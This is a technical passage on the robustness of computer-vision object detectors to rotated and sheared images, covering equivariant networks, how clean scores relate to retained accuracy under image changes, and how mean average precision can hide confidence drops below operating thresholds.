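Upright boxes also make tilted objects harder to separate from the background. *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box* (Liu, Pan and Lei, 2017) gives the example of a ship in a satellite image, where background fills about 60% of the upright box when the ship is near 45°. A two-stage detector classifies an object from the features inside its box, and for a tilted ship those features include more water and less of the ship. The paper's detector instead starts from template boxes at 30° steps, so each box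 has to cover only a narrow range of angles.

### Missing boxes and low-confidence boxes

A detector can fail on a turned object in two ways. It may still draw a good box but give it a low confidence, in which case a lower operating threshold brings the object back. Or it may produce no usable box at all, which no threshold can fix. Zlotnikov and colleagues call the latter prediction suppression. (It is unrelated to non-maximum suppression, which deletes duplicate boxes.)

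The candidate test distinguishes missing boxes from lower confidence. It checks whether each labelled object has any predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.01. The *existence rate* is the share of objects that have such a box. For objects that have one in both the original and the modified image, the test also compares the highest confidence in each. If the existence rate falls much more than confidence, the main problem is missing boxes.

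Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that missing boxes had a larger effect than lower confidence across their manipulations. The clearest evidence comes from photographs in which they replaced the background. In the least compatible fifth of the new scenes, box existence fell by 22.5% and confidence by 3.3%. Shrinking objects reduced box existence by 7.7% and confidence by 1.2%.

The evidence for rotation is much weaker. Averaged over five detectors, existence fell by 1.6% and confidence by 1.4%, a pattern the paper's appendix calls "balanced". The largest fall in existence for any detector and angle was 3.6%.

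These falls are much smaller than the 43% loss in AP50 on the rotated objects, and one reason may be that unrotated objects dilute them. Zlotnikov and colleagues specify that their background figures cover only the manipulated object, but they don't specify this for rotation. If the rotation figures include every object in each photograph, about seven on average, the falls on the rotated object itself could be around 10% each. Dilution would affect both figures equally, though, so if missing boxes were the main failure, the figures would still show it.

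The test also has limits. It counts a box with a confidence of 0.009 or an IoU of 0.49 as missing. Its definition includes overlap and confidence but not class, so a box labelled "dog" around an upturned sheep may count as a candidate. Some misclassified objects would then lower AP50 without changing the existence rate.

A second test, lowering the threshold step by step, fits the suppression account better. Zlotnikov and colleagues report that for every type of manipulation, some of the lost recall returned as the threshold fell, but a substantial gap remained even when it was near zero. For rotation, the two tests together suggest that detectors both miss boxes and assign lower confidence, but they don't establish that missing boxes are the larger problem.

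### Orientation or a clash with the scene

Rotating a single object changes both its appearance and its relation to the scene, and either change could make a detector miss it. Results on replaced backgrounds show that detectors can miss upright objects in the wrong surroundings, so a mismatch between the rotated object and its scene is a plausible explanation.

Detectors can lose a lot of accuracy even when objects don't clash with their scene, however. In COCO-Rot the whole photograph turns, so each object keeps its usual relation to the scene, yet turning the photographs closer to upright recovered 8.9 points. The way accuracy changes with angle also fits orientation bias better than a clash with the scene. An upside-down sheep clashes with its meadow at least as badly as a sideways one, but the detectors in Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests partly recovered near 180°. A half turn keeps vertical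 edges vertical and leaves the box's shape unchanged, so the features should be closer to those the detector learned from upright objects.

Their retraining experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Training YOLO26 on rotated objects recovered far more of the rotation loss than training on swapped backgrounds did. Rotation training barely helped with swapped backgrounds, where the share of AP50 that the detector kept rose from 0.346 to 0.348. The two weaknesses therefore look largely separate. But background training raised that share only to 0.385, so it may not have taught the detector to ignore scenes. The rotated training objects also stood in upright scenes, so training on them could have taught the detector to tolerate both their unusual appearance and their mismatch with the scene.

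A cleaner experiment would test all four combinations of upright or turned object and upright or turned scene. An upright object in a turned scene looks familiar but clashes with its surroundings, while an object in a photograph turned as a whole looks unfamiliar but matches its surroundings. It would also be useful to test turned objects on a plain background, because detectors cope fairly well without a scene. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, detectors kept an average of 95% of their AP50 when a solid colour replaced the background. If a turned object scored as badly on plain grey as in its original scene, the scene could not be the main cause.

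### Detectors built to turn with the image

Rotation-equivariant networks are designed so that their feature maps rotate with the image, which standard convolutions don't guarantee. They apply each filter in several orientations, usually four or eight, with shared weights. When the image turns 90 degrees, the response in one orientation's channel moves to another's. *ReDet* (2021) used such a backbone to detect objects in aerial images and added a step that extracts rotation-invariant features for each object.

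Small details, such as the size of a feature map, can break a network's rotation equivariance. A layer that keeps every second position in a row of four keeps positions 1 and 3, but after a half turn it keeps what were positions 4 and 2. In a row of three, it keeps the two ends either way. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore added a layer before each halving step to reduce even-sized maps to an odd size. Their detector, MessDet, was less sensitive to rotation than RTMDet.

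On DOTA, a standard set of aerial photographs, the strict version of MessDet scored an mAP of 79.12, the version without the extra layers scored 78.45, and RTMDet scored 78.85. The scores are close, but MessDet has about a third as many parameters as RTMDet. As the version without the extra layers trained, its features came closer to rotating exactly with the image, which suggests that this property helps aerial detection.

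Detectors described as "rotation-equivariant" have narrower guarantees than the name suggests. *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) proves equivariance only for quarter turns, and only up to the network's raw outputs, before box decoding and non-maximum suppression. For other angles, it relies on tests at every whole degree. *S³E-Det* (2026) criticizes earlier designs, including ReDet and MessDet, because their prediction stages don't preserve the structure that the backbone maintains.

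Strict equivariance might reduce accuracy on upright photographs, since it prevents the network from using the fact that the sky is usually at the top. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on COCO in *R2Det* by comparing strict filters with relaxed ones, which can depart slightly from exact rotations. The strict versions scored 0.4 points lower with two orientations, 0.5 lower with four and 0.7 lower with eight.

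The strict filters still did better than an ordinary network. On upright PASCAL VOC photographs, the smallest YOLOv8 detector scored 57.5 with normal filters, 62.8 with strict ones and 64.2 with relaxed ones, at nearly the same number of parameters. Sharing weights across orientations probably helps small networks most. On COCO, Wu, Liu and colleagues' full detector led YOLOv8 by 6.4 points at the smallest size and 2.9 at the medium size, although the two also differ in other parts of their design.

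Results from classification are mixed. *SRE-Conv* (2025) tested equivariant layers on 16 medical tasks. They were the most accurate on all 16 rotated test sets but ranked first or second on only 9 of the original ones, and the paper reports weaker results where images have a natural orientation. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. Classifiers with built-in invariance to quarter turns scored 13 points higher than those that learned it from rotated training images, and keeping the orientation information to the end added another 5.

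A milder approach rewards equivariance during pretraining without enforcing it. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a frozen backbone pretrained this way had the best COCO detection scores of those compared. Quarter turns were only one of the transformations used, and ImageNet accuracy was almost the same without them (69.17%) as with them (69.28%). The detection result is therefore stronger evidence that soft equivariance does no harm on upright images than that rotation in particular helps.

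### Extending the argument to shear

The filter calculation also holds for shear if the shear matrix replaces R, so a sheared image would need sheared filters to give matching features. A horizontal shear keeps horizontal edges horizontal but tilts vertical ones, by 26.6° at k = 0.5. From this we can infer that the shear should disturb the filters for vertical edges about as much as a 27° rotation does, and should hardly affect the filters for horizontal edges.

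Training photographs may also cover shear better than rotation, because people often photograph table tops and signs from an angle, which slants and squeezes them, but rarely photograph a room on its side. If so, a detector would lose less accuracy under a shear than under a rotation that changes its features by the same amount.

Rotation-equivariant layers should help only partly. Four quarter turns return a picture to its starting position, so four rotated copies of a filter cover them all. Repeated shears accumulate instead, so that two shears of 0.5 make a shear of 1. A finite set of sheared filters could cover a useful range but could not give the same exact guarantee. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) found a related limit in converting images from one style to another. In slanted views, similar parts of an image don't match after rotation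 alone, so the method adds a learnable affine adjustment to match them.

Relaxed filters are a small step toward handling shear. Wu, Liu and colleagues add a learnable number to each of the four entries of the rotation matrix. For the unrotated copy of the filter, adding k to the upper right entry gives exactly the shear S(k). When they stretched a picture of a monitor, the detection probability fell by 11% with strict filters and by 3% with relaxed ones. They tested only one image, and a stretch lacks the rotation that a shear includes.

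Shibata and colleagues' feature-map experiment would test this inference. A tester would shear the photograph by k, extract its features, shear the feature map by −k and run the unchanged detection head on the result. Any drop in accuracy beyond what blur and lost edges explain would come from the backbone.

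## Why a lower clean score tends to mean a larger loss

Among detectors of similar design, the one with the lower clean score usually scores lower on modified images too. It often has lower retention as well, meaning it keeps a smaller share of its clean score. The evidence for lower scores is strong and includes rotated images. The evidence for lower retention comes mostly from images with added noise, blur or similar damage, but eight detectors tested on rotated aerial photographs all had nearly the same retention.

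### Two claims about weaker detectors

Call the statement about scores the ranking claim and the statement about shares the retention claim. Suppose that a group of detectors falls roughly on a straight line, where C is the clean score and M the score on modified images:

$$M=a+bC,\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{M}{C}=b+\frac{a}{C}$$

The ranking claim requires only a positive slope b, but the retention claim also requires a negative a. If every detector loses exactly 18 points, then a = −18 and b = 1, so a detector with a clean score of 36 keeps 50% of it and one with 54 keeps 67%. If every detector loses half its score, then a = 0 and retention is the same for all of them, but the weaker detectors lose fewer points.

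Which model has the larger loss can therefore depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the clean score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, found that newer image classifiers made fewer errors on corrupted images, but concluded that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. They measured the points of accuracy that each classifier lost, relative to AlexNet's loss. ResNet-50 started from 76% accuracy and AlexNet from 57%, so ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its accuracy when both lost about the same number of points.

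### Damaged images

The clearest evidence on detectors comes from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to COCO's validation images at five severities each, and averaged the 75 scores. The points lost in this table follow from their clean and corrupted scores:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Points lost | Retention |
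|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, smaller | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, larger | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
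| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, larger | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |

Giving Faster R-CNN a stronger backbone raised its clean score by 5 points and left the loss under corruption at about 18 points, so retention rose. Michaelis and colleagues found the same constant loss for every type of corruption except blur. Detectors with better heads on the same ResNet-50 also had higher clean scores, but kept almost exactly half of their score under corruption. In both groups, detectors with higher clean scores also scored higher on corrupted images, but only stronger backbones increased retention. Michaelis and colleagues infer that a better head can't recover information that the backbone has already lost. Hybrid Task Cascade, which combined a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, also lost 18 points.

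A larger test supports the ranking claim. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared the clean scores of 61 detectors with each one's worst score across a long list of corruptions, and found a strong positive correlation. However, all the worst scores were close to zero because a few corruptions, including two kinds of motion blur, made nearly every detector fail. The correlation is therefore a weak basis for choosing between two good detectors.

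In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 versions of open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images that they pixelated by shrinking and re-enlarging them. They report that retention rose roughly linearly with clean score. From the smallest to the largest version of YOLO-World, for example, the clean score rose from 37.5 to 47.5 and retention from 0.14 to 0.27. Most of the outliers were models that had been fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

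The clean score predicts the loss much less well when detectors come from different families. One version of GLIP-T and the second-largest YOLO-World both scored 46.7 on clean images, but on pixelated images GLIP-T scored 25.7 and YOLO-World 9.6. GLIP-T has a transformer backbone and YOLO-World a convolutional one, and Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones generally had similar retention, even when the rest of their designs differed.

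Pixelation and noise destroy detail, whereas rotation keeps nearly all of it but puts it in an unfamiliar orientation. We can therefore infer little about rotation from the size of these losses. The backbone probably matters for rotation too, because Shibata and colleagues traced much of the rotation loss to it in their experiment with realigned feature maps. But a detector that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

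### Rotated aerial photographs

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for rotation in *REOBench*. They attached the same detection head, Oriented R-CNN, to eight backbones pretrained mostly on satellite and aerial images, trained each detector on the same schedule, and scored it on rotated aerial photographs from the DIOR dataset.

| Backbone | Clean mAP | Rotated mAP | Points lost | Retention |
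|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | 70.96 | 64.04 | 6.92 | 90.2% |
| RemoteCLIP, large | 70.20 | 63.52 | 6.68 | 90.5% |
| ScaleMAE | 70.20 | 63.44 | 6.76 | 90.4% |
| GeoRSCLIP, large | 69.80 | 62.68 | 7.12 | 89.8% |
| SatMAE++ | 65.20 | 59.14 | 6.06 | 90.7% |
| SatMAE | 62.30 | 56.60 | 5.70 | 90.9% |
| RemoteCLIP, base | 60.40 | 54.54 | 5.86 | 90.3% |
| GeoRSCLIP, base | 60.20 | 53.98 | 6.22 | 89.7% |

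Rotation didn't change the order of the detectors, so the ranking claim holds. The retention claim fails because a least-squares line through the eight pairs has a slope of 0.90 and passes almost exactly through the origin, with no detector more than 0.4 points from it. Stronger detectors lost slightly more points than weaker ones.

Li and colleagues concluded from the average loss over all twelve of their modifications that larger backbones may make detectors more sensitive. The large versions of RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP did lose more points than the base versions (6.2 and 6.4, against 5.5 for both), but all four lost about 9% of their clean score.

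Aerial photographs might hide a difference between detectors that would show up elsewhere. Cars and ships seen from above already point in every direction, so the training data cover rotated objects well. The remaining loss may come from objects cut off at the corners, blur from resampling or imperfect boxes, which would lower every detector's score by about the same share. Detectors have more to lose on ground-level photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests of five detectors on single rotated objects give some support to the retention claim, since the three newest designs kept somewhat more of their score than the two oldest, but five such different designs are too few to settle it.

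### A margin model

A simple model shows why the retention claim might hold. Give each object a margin, which measures how far the detector's evidence for the object exceeds the minimum for finding it. The detector finds an object if its margin is above zero. Large, unobstructed objects have large margins, and a better detector has a higher average margin μ. Suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and that a transformation such as a rotation subtracts s from every margin. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

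$$\text{clean rate}=\Phi(\mu),\qquad \text{modified rate}=\Phi(\mu-s)$$

With s = 1, three detectors with different average margins fare as follows:

| Average margin | Objects found, clean | Objects found, modified | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 34 | 32% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 34 | 59% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 14 | 86% |

The transformation does the same harm to every object, but the weakest detector only just found many of its objects, so it loses most of them. The strongest detector found most of its objects with room to spare. Retention rises with μ for any positive s, because the slope of its logarithm is

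$$\frac{\varphi(\mu-s)}{\Phi(\mu-s)}-\frac{\varphi(\mu)}{\Phi(\mu)}$$

where φ is the normal density. The ratio φ/Φ falls as its argument rises, so this difference is always positive.

The loss in points, by contrast, is largest for a detector in the middle of the range, which finds 69% of the objects before the change and 31% after it. For clean rates between 50% and 84%, the loss stays between 34 and 38 points. In the middle of the range, the model therefore predicts a nearly constant loss in points, like the one Michaelis and colleagues found across backbones.

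Treating mAP as if it were the share of objects found gives a rough test of the model on their numbers. Faster R-CNN's fall from 36.3 to 18.2 then corresponds to a shift of s = 0.56. For a detector with a clean score of about 41, the same shift predicts a corrupted score of about 22. Faster R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone did better than this, at 23.4, while Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has a stronger head on a ResNet-50 backbone, did worse, at 20.7. One explanation is that a stronger backbone raises the margins and shrinks the shift, while a better head raises the margins of clean objects but depends on features that are just as easily disturbed.

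For a mild transformation, the model predicts little difference in retention between detectors. The rotation result for the weakest of Li and colleagues' eight detectors implies s = 0.16. With the same shift, the strongest would retain 92.0% of its clean score, compared with 89.7% for the weakest. Its observed retention was 90.2%, which counts slightly against a fixed shift.

### Accuracy on the line

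Image classifiers give much larger samples for checking this kind of model. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on images from a different source. They first converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the average margin that would produce that accuracy. In the margin model, the converted clean and modified rates lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

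Miller and colleagues found that models' scores fell very close to a line for many kinds of change. The line explained over 99% of the variation for new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and 98% for satellite images taken in later years. Changing a model's size, training settings, training length or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

They also derived such a line from a simple theory. Each image is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the two classes form round normal clouds centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. The new data move the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to γσ. A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on how far the centres lie from its boundary in units of spread. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the Δ term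 hardly matters, and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

In this theory the change multiplies the margin, whereas in the margin model it subtracts from it. The ranking claim follows from both versions, but the retention claim follows only from subtraction. If a change halves every average margin, classifiers with accuracies of 69%, 84% and 98% keep 87%, 82% and 86% of their accuracy, so the weakest keeps the most. Multiplication makes sense for a choice between two classes, where a classifier that guesses stays at 50%. It suits detectors less well, because halving a negative margin would raise the score of a detector that finds fewer than half the objects.

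The theory also indicates when to expect outliers. The line depends on the classifier being independent of Δ, and training data that resemble the modified images break that condition. A detector trained on rotated photographs should therefore lie above the line for rotation. Extra training data don't always put a model above the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed the usual line on satellite images but a different one on photographs from wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may have helped with cameras in new positions.

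### When a weaker detector keeps more

Under some changes, the models' scores do not fall close to a line. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar samples were anywhere from about 50% accurate, which is chance, to 95% accurate on the new ones. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with the line explaining 44% of the variation.

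The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the models that did best on new data were not the best on familiar data, so choosing by clean score would miss them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

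Detectors have comparable weaknesses. Annotators draw boxes inconsistently, and the position of the sky helps to identify objects only while the camera is level. A detector that relies more on such cues could gain on COCO and lose on tilted photographs. None of the detector tests described here shows a reversal across a whole group of models, but there are reversals between particular detectors:

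- GLEE-Lite, an open-vocabulary detector with a convolutional backbone, scored 55.0 on clean images and 28.4 on pixelated ones after its second stage of training. GLEE-Plus, which has a transformer backbone, scored 44.0 and 36.2 after its first stage, according to Pathak and colleagues.
- ResNet-50 versions of three transformer-based detectors (DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR) had decent clean scores but did very badly on corrupted images in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*.

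A low clean score can also have causes unrelated to how easily a detector fails. FIBER-B, another open-vocabulary detector, scored 49.5 on COCO and kept 62% of that score under pixelation. Pathak and colleagues also tested a version trained further on RefCOCO, a dataset in which a phrase refers to a particular object in an image. It scored only 15.5 on clean images but kept 70%. Two similar versions scored 18.0 and 22.7 and kept 68% and 69%.

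The margin model explains this if the extra training made FIBER-B worse at COCO's task of finding every object of 80 classes without weakening the features its backbone extracts from the image. Suppose the model now always misses some objects and handles the rest as before. If q is the share it handles as before, its clean rate is qΦ(μ) and its modified rate is qΦ(μ − s), so q cancels and retention stays the same. If the objects it still finds are mostly easy ones, retention rises a little.

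The test images can lower the clean score too. In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on clean images from COCO and 36.4 on clean images from Cityscapes, which contains street scenes with many small objects. It kept 50% of its clean score on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. The clean scores are nearly equal, but the detectors learned from different images and were tested on objects of different sizes. Pathak and colleagues likewise found that detectors kept far more of their score on large objects and in images with only one or two objects.

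Loose training boxes can lower both the clean score and the retention, as they did for Kalra and colleagues' RetinaNet. That detector still found tilted objects about as well as the upright-trained version and only drew its boxes too large, so this case doesn't really support the retention claim.

### Effective robustness and COCO-O

Because clean scores predict so much, Taori and colleagues proposed subtracting what they predict. They give the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images but lost nearly three times as many points. Effective robustness compares each model's result with a baseline β, the accuracy expected on modified images for a given clean accuracy:

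$$\rho=M-\beta(C)$$

Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a line to the accuracies of ordinary models on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. They found that different architectures did little better than their clean accuracy predicted, and that training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. They define "relative robustness" as the change in M when someone applies a remedy to a model. Pathak and colleagues use the same term for retention, so readers need to check which meaning each paper uses.

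In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of more than 100 detectors. They collected 6,782 internet images that show COCO's 80 classes as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handicrafts, or in bad weather. They then fitted a line to 11 older detectors, which gave an expected score on these images of 0.45 times the clean score.

| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Retention | Effective robustness |
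|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% | −0.41 |
| Same, with NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | 40% | −2.00 |
| Same, trained on restyled images | 36.1 | 20.4 | 57% | +4.12 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 55% | +4.33 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 41% | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 42% | −1.49 |

The ranking claim has several exceptions. Using a different neck, the part of a detector that combines feature maps of different sizes, raised the clean score but lowered the score on COCO-O. Training on images repainted in the style of various artworks lowered the clean score but raised the COCO-O score. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, scored 4.6 points above the basic Faster R-CNN on COCO but only 0.7 points above it on COCO-O.

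Whether a detector looks unusually robust or just more accurate can depend on which detectors set the trend it is compared with. Mao and colleagues' trend line passes through the origin, so a detector has positive effective robustness exactly when it keeps more than 45% of its clean score. The five Faster R-CNN versions that differ only in their backbone don't follow such a line. They all lost between 20 and 22 points. The points lost under image damage were also nearly constant across backbones. Measured against a constant loss of 21 points, the PVTv2-B2 version would have an effective robustness of +0.3 instead of +4.33.

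These studies don't give a baseline for rotated photographs of everyday scenes. COCO-O's slope of 0.45 comes from drawings and images of bad weather, and Li and colleagues' slope of 0.90 comes from aerial photographs. None of the studies reports a line for shear.

### Comparing two detectors with unequal clean scores

Someone choosing a detector for a tilted camera should compare scores on images with the expected tilt. Retention and effective robustness are useful for testing whether a design or training method resists rotation, because that test needs to remove the effect of the clean score.

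To remove the effect of the clean score, the tester needs a trend that predicts the rotated score from the clean score, for the same images and angle. Ten or more ordinary detectors trained without large rotations are enough to fit it if they span the range of clean scores. Several sizes of one family aren't enough on their own, because they may share a weakness. The fit should use probit or logit scores and shouldn't extend beyond the range of the clean scores. Suppose one detector falls from 55 to 33 and another from 40 to 28, and the trend predicts 35 for the first and 23 for the second. Effective robustness is the actual rotated score minus the predicted one, so it is −2 for the first detector and +5 for the second. The second detector has the lower clean score, but it resists rotation better than the trend predicts.

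If detectors with higher clean scores tend to keep a larger share of them, two detectors that keep the same share aren't necessarily equally robust. Cascade Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet both kept 50% of their clean scores in Michaelis and colleagues' tests. But judging by the Faster R-CNN models with stronger backbones, Cascade Mask R-CNN, with a clean score of 41.2, should have scored about 23.3 on corrupted images, and it scored 20.7.

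With only a few models to test, it's simpler to match the clean scores. Many detectors come in several sizes, so a tester can choose the sizes whose clean scores are closest and compare their scores on rotated images directly. Matching clean scores by stopping the stronger model's training early is riskier. Early stopping moved classifiers along the line in Miller and colleagues' tests, but Mao and colleagues did not find that detectors tended to become more robust with longer training, so long training may raise the clean score while adding little to the score on unusual images.

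The angle should be large enough to separate the detectors. At 90% retention, the differences between Li and colleagues' detectors were barely larger than expected noise, and at 14% retention a small gain looks very large. Testing at several angles avoids both problems and shows whether the detectors' ranking changes with angle.

Detectors must also be scored under the same conditions for a fair comparison. Pathak and colleagues list clean scores of up to 88.8 for RegionCLIP, far above what ordinary detectors reach on COCO, which suggests an easier test, such as one that supplies the correct boxes. If one detector's clean score is surprisingly low, comparing its AP50 with its AP75 can show signs of loose training boxes. It also helps to check that its training covered the same classes and kind of task. Two detectors with the same clean score and the same loss can still miss different numbers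 of objects.

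## When mean average precision overstates robustness

A detector can keep all of its mean average precision (mAP) on tilted photographs while the system that uses it stops finding objects. This usually happens because tilt lowers the detector's confidence scores. A deployed system acts only on boxes that score above its operating threshold, and mAP applies no such threshold. Averaging over objects, classes and angles can also hide losses, as can a lenient box-overlap requirement.

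### Scores that shrink together

Average precision (AP) uses confidence scores only to sort detections. If rotating the photographs halved the confidence of all seven detections in the earlier worked example, which range from 0.95 down to 0.10, their order would not change and AP would stay at 0.683. But a system with a threshold of 0.5, which found three of the five objects in the upright photographs, would report no detections in the rotated ones, because the highest confidence would be 0.475.

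Applying any strictly increasing function g to the confidences, such as halving them, doesn't change the ranked list, so precision and recall at every rank stay the same. Oksuz and colleagues note that the scores could all be around 0.01 without changing AP. COCO's scoring program ranks each class separately, so g can differ between classes. AP can change only if the software discards low-confidence detections or caps the number of detections before scoring.

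*Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) tested mAP on COCO's validation images with a simulated detector that drew a perfect box around every object. The simulation varied the detector's confidence in the correct class and spread the remainder evenly over the other classes. The mAP didn't change as long as the correct class kept the highest confidence. With 80 classes, any confidence above 1/80 is enough, so a detector that gave the correct class 2% confidence for every object would have a perfect score.

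All of this assumes that the rotated photographs are ranked separately. If a tester pools them with the upright photographs, the lower-confidence boxes on rotated objects fall below false alarms from the upright ones. Pooling the seven detections with copies whose confidence scores are halved lowers AP from 0.683 to 0.61 or 0.62, depending on how the program breaks a tie. A test set that mixes angles, such as COCO-Rot, can therefore reveal part of a confidence shift that scoring each angle separately would hide.

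Real rotations don't shrink every score by the same factor. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests of rotated objects, the average confidence of the surviving boxes fell by only 1.4%. A uniform halving is best seen as the limiting case of a more common problem, in which some correct boxes fall below the threshold but drop only a place or two in the ranking.

### Boxes below the operating threshold

Suppose that rotation lowers the confidence of the correct detection at 0.70 to 0.45 and leaves the other six detections unchanged. The detection drops one place in the ranking, below the false alarm at 0.50, and AP falls by only about 2%, from 0.683 to 0.667. But at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system now finds two objects instead of three, with the same two false alarms.

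The correct box at 0.45 still earns most of its credit because AP covers every threshold down to zero. As Oksuz and colleagues point out, cutting detections off at any confidence can only remove area from under the precision-recall curve, so AP is highest with no cut-off at all. Hall and colleagues measured what the cut-off does on COCO's 5,000 validation images, which contain 36,781 labelled objects:

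| Detector | Lowest confidence kept | mAP | Objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 8,999 | 4,746 |
| SSD-300 | 0.05 | 19.3 | 21,961 | 324,067 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 29.7 | 17,390 | 7,728 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.05 | 30.1 | 23,447 | 50,074 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt | 0.5 | 37.4 | 24,523 | 20,444 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt | 0.05 | 39.0 | 29,922 | 130,009 |

The counts of objects and false alarms come from Hall and colleagues' own matching rule, which has no fixed IoU limit, so they correspond only roughly to COCO's, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. For SSD-300, an early one-pass detector, lowering the score cut-off to 0.05 raised mAP by 4.3 points and increased false alarms from about one per image to 65. More than half of the objects it found at 0.05 had scores below 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would never report them.

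Low-confidence boxes supplied about 22% of SSD-300's higher score and 1% of YOLOv3's, so two detectors with equal retention may rely on them to different degrees. Rotation may also change that reliance. If a detector gives tilted objects lower confidence scores, a larger share of its rotated mAP will come from boxes that deployed systems discard.

### False alarms and duplicates that cost little

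In the same cut-off experiment, mAP rises while false alarms multiply. One reason is that false alarms ranked below the last correct detection don't affect AP, however many there are.

AP also partly hides false alarms in the middle of the list. It records precision only at correct detections, so a false alarm has no effect until the next correct detection. Hall and colleagues tested this with duplicates. They gave every object several perfect boxes, all with a confidence of 1, and listed each object's boxes together. With two boxes per object, half of all detections are wrong, but AP is higher than the 0.5 one would expect. At the third object's first box, for example, the list so far contains three correct boxes and only two duplicates, so the precision there is 0.6.

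In general, with two boxes per object, the k-th correct box arrives after k − 1 duplicates. For a class with n objects, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{2k-1}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The second term is the error, and it shrinks as the class grows:

| Objects in the class | AP with one duplicate per object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
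| 9 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

Hall and colleagues found this pattern on real labels. On all 5,000 validation images, mAP was slightly higher than expected at each number of duplicates. On the first 100 images it was far higher, because most classes had only a few objects. Even in the full validation set, COCO's toaster class is at the worse end of the table, with only nine objects. Rotating a small sample of photographs to save time, or splitting the validation set among a dozen angles, moves other classes towards that end.

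Equal confidences are an artificial case, and Hall and colleagues describe their scenarios as extreme. But mAP is even more misleading when confidences differ slightly. When they gave each object's first box a confidence of 1 and its duplicates 0.9, every correct box ranked above every duplicate, so mAP was perfect however many duplicates they added. Any system with a threshold below 0.9 would have reported all the duplicates.

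Hidden false alarms are probably a smaller problem than hidden misses under rotation, because when Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated one object in their tests, misses nearly doubled and the number of false alarms hardly changed.

### Hedging

Some detectors systematically produce weak duplicates. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) calls this hedging, because a network that is uncertain about an object can return several answers with almost no loss in score if one is right. Spatial hedging produces slightly different outlines of the same object, while category hedging repeats the same outline with different class labels.

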